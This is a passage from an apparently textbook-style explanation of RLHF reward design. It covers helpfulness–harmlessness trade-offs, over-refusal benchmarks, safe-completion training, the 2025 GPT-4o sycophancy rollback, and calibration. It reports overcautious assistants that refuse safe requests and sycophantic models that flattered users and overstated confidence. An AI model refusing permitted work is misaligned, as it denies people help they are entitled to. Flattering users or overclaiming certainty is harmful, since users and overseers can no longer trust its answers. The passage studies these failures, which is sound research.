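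The final decision should rest on human comparisons, which a team can use sparingly. If people compare the current snapshot with the best earlier one 400 times, a win rate below 45% for the current snapshot is good evidence that the policy has got worse. The team can then return to the earlier snapshot. It can also add most of these comparisons to the training data for the next preference model and keep the rest for testing it.

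## Balancing helpfulness, harmlessness and other aims

Fresh comparisons and ensembles make it harder for a policy to exploit errors in its preference model. But even a preference model without errors has to trade off conflicting aims. The most helpful answer to a request for a scam email is a convincing one, which could harm the people who receive it. An assistant could avoid such harm by refusing every request, but then it would be useless.

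### One preference model for both aims

Bai and colleagues measured this conflict by training preference models on different mixtures of their helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They varied the shares in steps of 10%, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, and used 42,000 comparisons each time. Preference models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other.

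Preference models trained only on helpfulness agree with harmlessness labels less than half the time. A model that had learned nothing relevant would agree about half the time, so these models must have learned something that favours the more harmful answer. If a worker asks for help planning a bank robbery, for example, such a model will tend to score the more detailed plan higher, while the harmlessness labels favour the other answer.

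Training on a mixture of data for both aims avoided this problem, and the exact proportions mattered less in larger models. Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model trained this way may first classify the type of request and then score the answer accordingly. Larger models may be better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones.

The team also tried giving the harmlessness comparisons more weight in the loss, because it had fewer of them than helpfulness comparisons. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 points in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5 points in the largest (52 billion).

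Some pairs of aims don't conflict like this. When the researchers mixed their conversation data with comparisons of summaries, large preference models did as well on each task as models trained for that task alone.

### Why early assistants were over-cautious

Earlier in the same project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. When Bai and colleagues looked at the preference scores separately for harmlessness and helpfulness prompts, the harmlessness scores were near the top of the range found in the training comparisons, while the helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. They concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and probably under-optimized helpfulness.

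Refusing is easier to learn than being helpful. A policy can score well on harmful requests just by recognizing them and replying with something like "I can't answer that," while being helpful takes a different answer to every request.

The way the team collected its data made the problem worse. Because workers in the harmlessness task picked the more harmful answer at every turn, their conversations tended to deteriorate. The preference model learned what to avoid from these comparisons, but beyond the first turn they included no good replies to harmful requests, such as one that explains the harm and tries to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues informally called an assistant that could do this a "hostage negotiator".

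They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. For future datasets, they planned to have workers choose the best answer to a harmful request. Meta did something similar for the assistant in *Llama 2* (2023). Its workers wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, then chose the safest reply under guidelines that the assistant should explain the risks and add further information where possible.

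*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure at OpenAI, where the first policy trained on human safety labels refused every safe request in the test set. The comparisons contained too few cases in which a refusal of a safe request ranked low, so the preference model hadn't learned to penalize such refusals. This gap arose even though the labellers had detailed instructions and months of experience with similar prompts. A team can check for this gap before training by counting how often a refusal is ranked below a better answer, separately for safe and harmful requests.

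### Weights and thresholds

A team can also train a separate preference model for each aim and combine their scores during reinforcement learning, so that it can change the balance without collecting new labels. The simplest method is a weighted sum: the helpfulness score plus w times the safety score, where w is the weight given to safety. The table applies this sum to three invented answers to one risky request.

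| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum with w = 0.5 | Sum with w = 2 | Sum with w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | −1 | 2.5 | 1 | −5 |
| Partial | 2 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 6 |
| Refusal | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 7 |

The full answer scores highest if w is below 0.67, and the refusal scores highest if w is above 6. The partial answer scores highest in between, so the team has plenty of room for error here. But a different request may need a different weight, and sometimes the partial answer won't score highest at any weight. Suppose it scored only 0 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. With w at 2, it would get 0.6 while the other two answers both got 1. The full answer would score highest at any lower weight, and the refusal at any higher weight.

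Choosing the most helpful answer among those with a safety score of at least 0 would select the partial answer in both cases. *Llama 2* used a related rule. Meta trained one preference model for safety and one for helpfulness, and converted the safety score to a scale from 0 to 1. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to provoke unsafe answers or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then put the resulting scores on a common scale.

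On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. When a prompt had no tag, an unsafe answer that scored above the threshold could therefore earn a high reward for being helpful. On tagged prompts, helpfulness didn't count at all, so with the scores in the table, the refusal would earn the highest reward even though the partial answer is acceptably safe.

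Each of Meta's two preference models was more accurate on its own aim. On helpfulness comparisons in which people rated one answer significantly better, the helpfulness model was right 81% of the time and the safety model 65%. On equally clear safety comparisons, the safety model was right 94% of the time and the helpfulness model 90%. The two aims conflicted less than in Bai and colleagues' data, perhaps because safe answers were also supposed to be informative under Meta's guidelines.

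### Learning the weight during training

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) set a limit on harm and adjusted the weight on harm automatically during training. Their crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. Workers agreed with one another on 69% of the helpfulness judgments and 67% of the safety judgments, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

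The safety labels are needed because an ordinary preference score has no meaningful zero, so any limit on it would be arbitrary. Dai and colleagues trained a cost model, a preference model that gives more harmful answers higher scores, and added a term to its loss for each safety label. The term treats the labelled answer as if it had been compared with an imaginary answer that always scores 0 and lies on the border between safe and unsafe. This pushes the scores of unsafe answers above 0 and those of safe answers below it.

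The policy then maximizes

helpfulness − λ × cost

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training. If the average cost of the policy's answers is above the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. If the average is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

Ideally, every answer would have to meet the limit. Dai and colleagues found this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, which allows some unsafe answers if enough safe ones balance them. In the table's example, where cost is the negative of safety, the best policy under an average limit of 0 gives the full answer a third of the time and the partial answer otherwise. Its average safety is exactly 0 and its average helpfulness is 2.33, compared with 2 for always giving the partial answer. A stricter limit can counter this. Requiring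 an average safety of 0.5 makes the partial answer the best choice every time.

The researchers applied the method for three rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small open assistant. The share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful on a set of mostly risky prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the final assistant as more helpful. Each round brought new comparisons, and the later ones added prompts from researchers who had tried to break the previous version, so these gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

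A more direct test compared one round of the method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one aim but worsened the other, and in GPT-4's evaluation even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the changing multiplier. In theory, once λ settles, the best policy is also optimal for a weighted sum with the weight fixed at that value. The advantage must therefore come from finding a better value than the seven tested, or from adjusting the weight as the policy changes.

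Later work has mostly changed how the limit applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three successors. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO trains the policy directly on labelled data, as direct preference optimization does. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances the two scores while it generates an answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty to enforce the constraint.

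### Written rules

Preference models are useful for qualities that are hard to define, such as humour. A good refusal is much easier to describe, so Mu and colleagues wrote down what one should look like. Their policy sorts requests into those the assistant should answer, those it should refuse briefly, and those it should refuse with more care. For example, when someone asks for methods of self-harm, the refusal should acknowledge the person's emotional state.

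One method, the rule-based reward, breaks the desired behaviour into simple statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, and it is added to the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness.

The weights are fitted to comparisons that a language model generated for the purpose. For each of about 6,700 prompts, the model wrote an ideal answer and three worse ones, such as a refusal that scolds the user. Fitting adjusts the weights until the better answer in each pair has a total reward at least one point higher. If an ideal refusal scores 2.0 and a scolding one scores 1.4, the loss is 0.4, and it reaches zero when the gap grows to 1. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers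 used to refine the grader's instructions.

Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on helpfulness alone and with adding human safety labels, after correcting the data that had caused blanket refusals. Researchers on the team provided the first two columns of results without knowing which model had written each answer. The last column comes from an automatic check on 790 unsafe prompts that people had sent to chatbots.

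| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | No disallowed content on unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The paper's main measure combines the first two columns into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. Rule-based rewards scored 97.1, helpfulness-only training 95.8 and human labels 91.7. The score makes the helpfulness-only policy look safer than it is, because people judged 283 of the 353 prompts in that test to be safe requests, which gave the policy few opportunities to produce disallowed content. It produced such content on almost a third of the unsafe prompts.

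Rules clearly reduced over-refusal in this experiment but led to somewhat more unsafe answers than human labels did. Whether this is better overall depends on how harmful the extra unsafe answers are, which the F1 score does not measure. The rules also need a capable grader. The smallest model that Mu and colleagues tried judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, compared with 94% for the largest, and policies refused fewer safe requests when the grader was larger.

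### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that refuses to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench test assistants on requests like this.

Average helpfulness scores can fail to show that an assistant is refusing more harmless requests. Meta trained six versions of *Llama 2* with different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 samples, alongside some 900,000 helpfulness samples. As safety improved, the average helpfulness score stayed constant, but false refusals became more common, both on ordinary requests and on 210 borderline ones, such as a request for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. Even with all the safety data, the assistant wrongly refused only about 0.05% of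 ordinary requests, though the rate on borderline requests was much higher.

Over-refusal was still common in some recent systems that accept spoken questions. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), every audio model tested refused some harmless requests that seemed harmful, with average rates of 66.2% for Gemini-2.5, 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni. The rates fell for all models when the researchers added a written description of the background. These figures can't be applied to text assistants, and they don't show how often users are refused in practice. If one request in a hundred resembled those in such a benchmark, and a model refused half of them, that would affect 0.5% of all requests.

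Results also depend on what counts as a refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) follows OR-Bench in counting both direct refusals and indirect ones, in which the assistant offers alternatives without answering the question. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead uses a five-point scale, on which a reply that offers a useful safe alternative gets a 2 and one that scolds the user and refuses even related safe requests gets a 5. Counting every indirect refusal as a failure makes sense for harmless requests. But a useful alternative may be the best reply to a harmful request, and it gets no credit under a yes-or-no count.

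The same paper adds avoiding refusals as a separate aim. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a Skywork preference model's score and a language model's verdict on whether the answer is a refusal.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

A policy trained to refuse bad requests has to judge what the user intends, which is often impossible from the request alone. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example from OpenAI's o3 in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. o3 answered in full when asked in technical language for the specifications of a circuit to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused outright when the same request was worded more suspiciously.

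OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer. The policy first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational details, and a refusal with a reason and constructive alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one model scores each answer's safety from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

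reward = helpfulness × safety

A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and receives no reward, however helpful it is. Among safe answers, more helpful ones receive more reward. Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal well or suggesting a legitimate way to reach the user's goal. If a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and one with good alternatives scores 0.5, training favors the second. This reward addresses a gap that Bai and colleagues had found in their own data, which did not distinguish thoughtful replies to harmful requests from curt ones.

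The method can still reward an answer with a minor safety violation more than a completely safe one. For example, a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.7 would receive a reward of 0.7, while a completely safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6 would receive 0.6. The method therefore depends heavily on how the safety model grades borderline answers.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had a reasoning model grade the answers. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about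 illicit behaviour, although the researchers think the additional failures were mostly less severe.

The helpfulness result needs some care to interpret because the grading scale rewards much the same behaviour as the training did. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with concrete alternatives a 3. The result also covers only safe answers, which may come from somewhat different prompts for each version.

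Three to five outside reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version's answer more helpful 30% of the time. The rest were ties. Both results favour safe-completion training, but OpenAI ran the study and the prompts aren't public.

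OpenAI also used safe-completion training in GPT-5. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 is newer and more capable, so safety training may account for only part of that difference. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the training raised helpfulness by about half a point and left safety unchanged.

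*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work by other researchers on training methods that encourage explanations and safer alternatives over bare refusals.

### When user approval became a reward

Helpfulness can also conflict with honesty, because people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

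The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they can favour agreeable answers.

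User ratings can be a useful signal and still teach a policy to flatter if they have too much weight. OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave its reward signals, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings put the flattering answer 1.5 points ahead. If the two weights add up to 1, the honest answer gets the higher total as long as user ratings have a weight below 0.4. Above that, the policy learns to flatter, even though each signal still gives the same scores.

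OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Its standard evaluations didn't measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added as a reward in training, so it was poorly suited to detecting whether the model had learned to please people at the expense of accuracy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the user results were positive.

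OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and saw by 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback (in a passage reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison) and acknowledged that one default personality couldn't suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

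OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. These measures would help catch a similar failure. They don't determine how much weight user ratings should have, and OpenAI still considers them useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Costs in capability

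Researchers have also worried that training an assistant to be helpful and harmless makes it less capable, a loss often called an alignment tax. In 2022, Bai and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. Small models got worse. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every test except TriviaQA, which measures factual recall. With worked examples, they did about as well as before RLHF.

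RLHF also made small code models worse at writing Python functions and large ones better, although the human feedback contained almost no code. The gains were modest, and adding a few worked examples to the original code model's prompt worked slightly better. RLHF may therefore have made existing skills easier to use without adding new ones. The small models may also have been at an unfair disadvantage, because nearly all the preference data came from models with 52 billion parameters.

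Mu and colleagues later tested whether adding safety training to an assistant already trained to be helpful made it less capable. Their large model scored 75.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after helpfulness training alone, 75.6% when safety training used human labels and 74.4% when it used rule-based rewards. The largest difference is about 1.2 standard errors. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, both kinds of safety training scored slightly higher than helpfulness training alone, also within the margin of error. Safety training probably lowered scores on these tests by little, if at all.

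Average scores can hide the loss of a particular skill. While developing *Llama 2*, Meta noticed that its third RLHF version had become worse at writing rhyming poems despite improving overall. Each version had learned only from the best answers of the one before. Meta reports that adding top answers from all earlier versions to the training data fixed the problem.

Wang and colleagues more recently found that RLHF improved Nemotron-Cascade in mathematics and coding but not in following exact instructions. These results are for RLHF as a whole, so they don't measure how much harmlessness training alone weakens other skills. A team can measure this for its own assistant by training two versions that differ only in their safety data and testing each important skill separately.

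## Whether the trained assistant knows how sure to be

An assistant that keeps its skills through preference training can still mislead people if it sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers. A calibrated assistant is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. A calibrated preference model doesn't guarantee this, because that model's calibration only means that it accurately predicts how often people will choose one answer over another.

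### Where the confidence comes from

On a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the probability the model gives to the letter it chooses as its confidence. Open questions are harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. For these, researchers can sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and use the share in the largest group as the confidence. They can also ask the assistant to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain".

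A model's answer to a question can conflict with what it says when asked whether it knows the answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite when asked for a brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, the same model said it didn't know when asked directly, then invented a detailed wrong answer when asked whether it knew. The paper's training method is meant to make the two kinds of reply agree.

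### Why preference training narrows the answers

Ordinary text prediction tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a model gives 70% to answers that are right only 60% of the time, its average loss on a two-way choice is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining usually makes such easy improvements, provided that the model can predict its answer before it starts writing.

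Reinforcement learning has no such correction. In an invented example, the starting model gives one answer a probability of 70% and its only rival 30%, and on questions like this the favoured answer is right 70% of the time. The preference model is also calibrated, and labellers always choose the correct answer, so it scores the favoured answer 0.85 points higher. With the KL coefficient β at 1, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of 7 to 3 by 7/3, which raises the favoured answer's probability to 84%. With β at 0.1, the probability rises above 99.9%, although the answer is still right only 70% of the time.

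Training in this example has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature, so raising the temperature undoes it. With β at 1, dividing the log-probabilities by 2 and rescaling turns 84% back into 70%.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. A policy trained from these models with the reinforcement learning method of Bai and colleagues looked very miscalibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. At that temperature, a 99% probability in a two-way choice becomes 86%. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

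OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that a highly calibrated pretrained model was less calibrated after post-training. Calibration can still be fairly good after post-training, however. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical exam questions an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but the two models differ in more than size.

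### Asking the assistant to state its confidence

Users normally see words, not token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether five assistants could state their confidence more accurately than their sampled answers revealed it. The questions covered trivia, science exams and common misconceptions. This table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-4:

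| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.067 | 0.165 | 0.334 |
| Stated with a single guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

GPT-4's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy on all three tests, and listing four guesses with a probability for each helped on the two harder ones. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Temperature scaling helped much less here than in Anthropic's experiment, so uniform narrowing doesn't explain every assistant's miscalibration.

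Stated confidence was not always better than sampling. On SciQ and TruthfulQA, Claude 1's stated confidence in a single guess did slightly worse than confidence estimated by sampling its answers, and the results for Llama-2-70B-Chat were mixed. Reasoning step by step before stating a confidence didn't help. A lower calibration error also didn't always mean that the confidence was better at picking out mistakes. When GPT-4 answered only the TriviaQA questions on which it was most confident, sampling was a slightly better way to choose which ones to skip. The results are evidence that preference training can leave usable information about uncertainty, but they are weak evidence about current products because all five assistants date from 2023.

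### Preference models that favour a confident tone

Preference training can also make an assistant's stated confidence less reliable, if the preference model has learned from labellers' choices to reward a confident tone. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested preference models for this bias with answers from RewardBench. They made two copies of each answer, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10, and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The preference models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even for answers that the benchmark counts as worse.

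The researchers then tested two models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Before preference training, the models' stated confidence varied fairly widely. Afterward, they mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. PPO-M fine-tunes the preference model on answers with random confidence scores attached, teaching it to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the preference model alone and changes the reward. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what is left, and compares the score with a running average:

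reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

If the running average score is 1, an answer that scores 2 receives a reward of 2.8 if its stated confidence is 90% and 1.2 if it is 10%. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%. Neither fix requires anyone to label which answers are correct.

The table shows ECE for Llama 3 8B, averaged over the six test sets in the paper, when the model answered without reasoning first.

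| Training | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.43 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 |
| Ordinary PPO, with confidence requested in a quarter of single-turn prompts | 0.46 |
| PPO-M | 0.37 |
| PPO-C | 0.33 |

Ordinary PPO lowered this model's expected calibration error (ECE) on four of the six test sets, although the paper states that it made calibration worse. The error probably fell because accuracy rose while confidence had little room to rise. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, for example, accuracy went from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply an average stated confidence of about 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. The harm to calibration was clearer when the training prompts included a request for a confidence level and the unrepaired preference model rewarded high ones.

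Both repairs reduced the error, but the assistant's stated confidence still did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.61 across the six tests. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from lower confidence overall.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

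The largest recent comparison is by Nakkiran and colleagues, who ran more than 650 evaluations on four families of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the 50 with how often its answer was right. Models trained only to predict text were nearly all well calibrated when they answered directly, regardless of size or accuracy. Many of the versions trained as assistants were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

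Those assistants went through different mixtures of post-training, so the overall comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. To isolate it, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison covers only one fairly old base model, but the result agrees with the theory, since neither DPO nor reinforcement learning uses a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.

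Reasoning also disrupts calibration, even without preference training. When the text-only models reasoned through school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 samples, so they seemed underconfident. A model that works out its answer as it writes can't estimate in advance how likely it is to reach that answer, so agreement between samples is a less reliable measure of confidence for models that reason at length.

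Several papers propose ways to restore the calibration that post-training removes. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) adds a stage of imitation training after reinforcement learning and reports that this restored calibration on seven tasks for Qwen3-4B. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, by Xiao, Hou and colleagues, fine-tunes with a loss that includes calibration error. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) leaves the assistant unchanged and uses its pretrained version to correct its confidence. It also warns that better calibration may lead people to trust wrong answers more. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

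### Does training for sycophancy harm calibration?

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 showed that rewarding approval can make an assistant flatter its users. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) asked whether such a reward also distorts the model's probabilities on questions where nobody is seeking agreement.

Sahoo compared three versions of Qwen3-8B. One had no further training, and a neutral version was trained to imitate correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions. The sycophantic version was trained with GRPO for 750 steps on the same questions, but each prompt included a wrong answer and a request to agree with it. The reward was 1 point for agreeing, −1 for contradicting and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely". Sahoo tested all three versions on 1,000 multiple-choice MMLU questions in five subjects and measured confidence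 as the probability the model gave its chosen letter.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | ECE | Largest gap in any bin | Accuracy | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.097 | 0.199 | 55.6% | 0.060 |
| Neutral | 0.099 | 0.213 | 53.9% | 0.037 |
| Sycophantic | 0.103 | 0.223 | 54.9% | 0.042 |

The differences are in the expected direction but tiny. Sycophantic training raised ECE by 0.006 compared with no further training, while the 95% interval for each figure is about 0.05 wide. Differences at least this large would arise by chance about 40% of the time (p = 0.38 against the untrained version and 0.41 against the neutral one). Sahoo acknowledges this and estimates that detecting such a small effect would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The experiment didn't produce the "calibration collapse" in the paper's title, which describes where the trend might lead.

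Recalibration worked well for all three versions. Sahoo used matrix scaling, a more flexible form of temperature scaling that fits 20 numbers and can also change which option gets the highest probability. When Sahoo fitted it on 200 of the questions and tested it on the other 800, the sycophantic version was better calibrated than the version with no further training. Sahoo stresses that the sycophantic version was still slightly worse calibrated than the neutral one, and takes this as damage that recalibration couldn't remove. A gap of 0.005 is weak support for that, especially since the order reversed when Sahoo used only 50 questions for fitting.

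The study may have found little because the training was mild. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. The model had already been post-trained as an assistant, so the experiment can't show what preference training does to a pretrained model. The experiment also leaves open whether a sycophantic assistant becomes overconfident specifically when a user has stated an opinion, where one would expect the problem to be worst.

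### A reward that favours overclaiming

Sahoo proposes, but didn't test, adding a term to the reward that penalizes the gap between confidence and correctness:

−|confidence − correct|

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty disappears when the assistant is fully confident and right, but an assistant usually can't know whether it is right, so the average penalty is what matters.

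Take an answer that is right 70% of the time, and call the confidence q. The gap is 1 − q when the answer is right and q when it is wrong, so the expected reward is

−[0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q] = −0.7 + 0.4q

This rises with q, so the assistant does best by claiming 100%. If the answer were right only 40% of the time, the same calculation would give −0.4 − 0.2q, and the lowest possible confidence would be best. The reward therefore pushes confidence to one extreme or the other.

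Squaring the gap fixes this. The expected reward becomes −[0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q²], which is highest when 1.4 × (1 − q) = 0.6 × q, or q = 0.7.

| Stated confidence | Expected reward, absolute gap | Expected reward, squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 70% | −0.42 | −0.21 |
| 90% | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| 100% | −0.30 | −0.30 |

A scoring rule is proper when stating one's true confidence gives the best expected score. The squared gap, known as the Brier score, is proper, but the absolute gap is not. PPO-C has a similar weakness to Sahoo's reward because its adjustment is also linear in the stated confidence. Whenever the assistant's expected score is above the running average, even slightly, claiming 100% confidence gives the highest expected reward.

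### Training with a proper scoring rule

A proper rule is not enough on its own. If the Brier score were the entire reward, an assistant could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with a reward for being right:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

The reward provably favours both giving the answer most likely to be right and stating an honest confidence in it. If an answer has probability p of being right and the assistant states its confidence as p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². With honest confidence, an answer that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns nothing.

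The proof fails for the logarithmic score, even though that rule is proper, because its penalties have no limit. With that score, an answer that is right 60% of the time and given with honest confidence would receive 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state its confidence. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to detect missing evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

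| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward alone, the model was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and had an expected calibration error of 0.37. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. We would expect these results if the model claimed to be nearly certain every time. The combined reward removed most of the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

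Rewarding the model for calibration improved its calibration much more than asking it to analyze its uncertainty did. The model trained only for correctness still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34 when it wrote such an analysis, while the model trained for calibration had an ECE of 0.09 without one.

Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern. Replacing the correctness reward with the combined one lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. A short stage of imitation training beforehand lowered ECE further, to 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on other subjects, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

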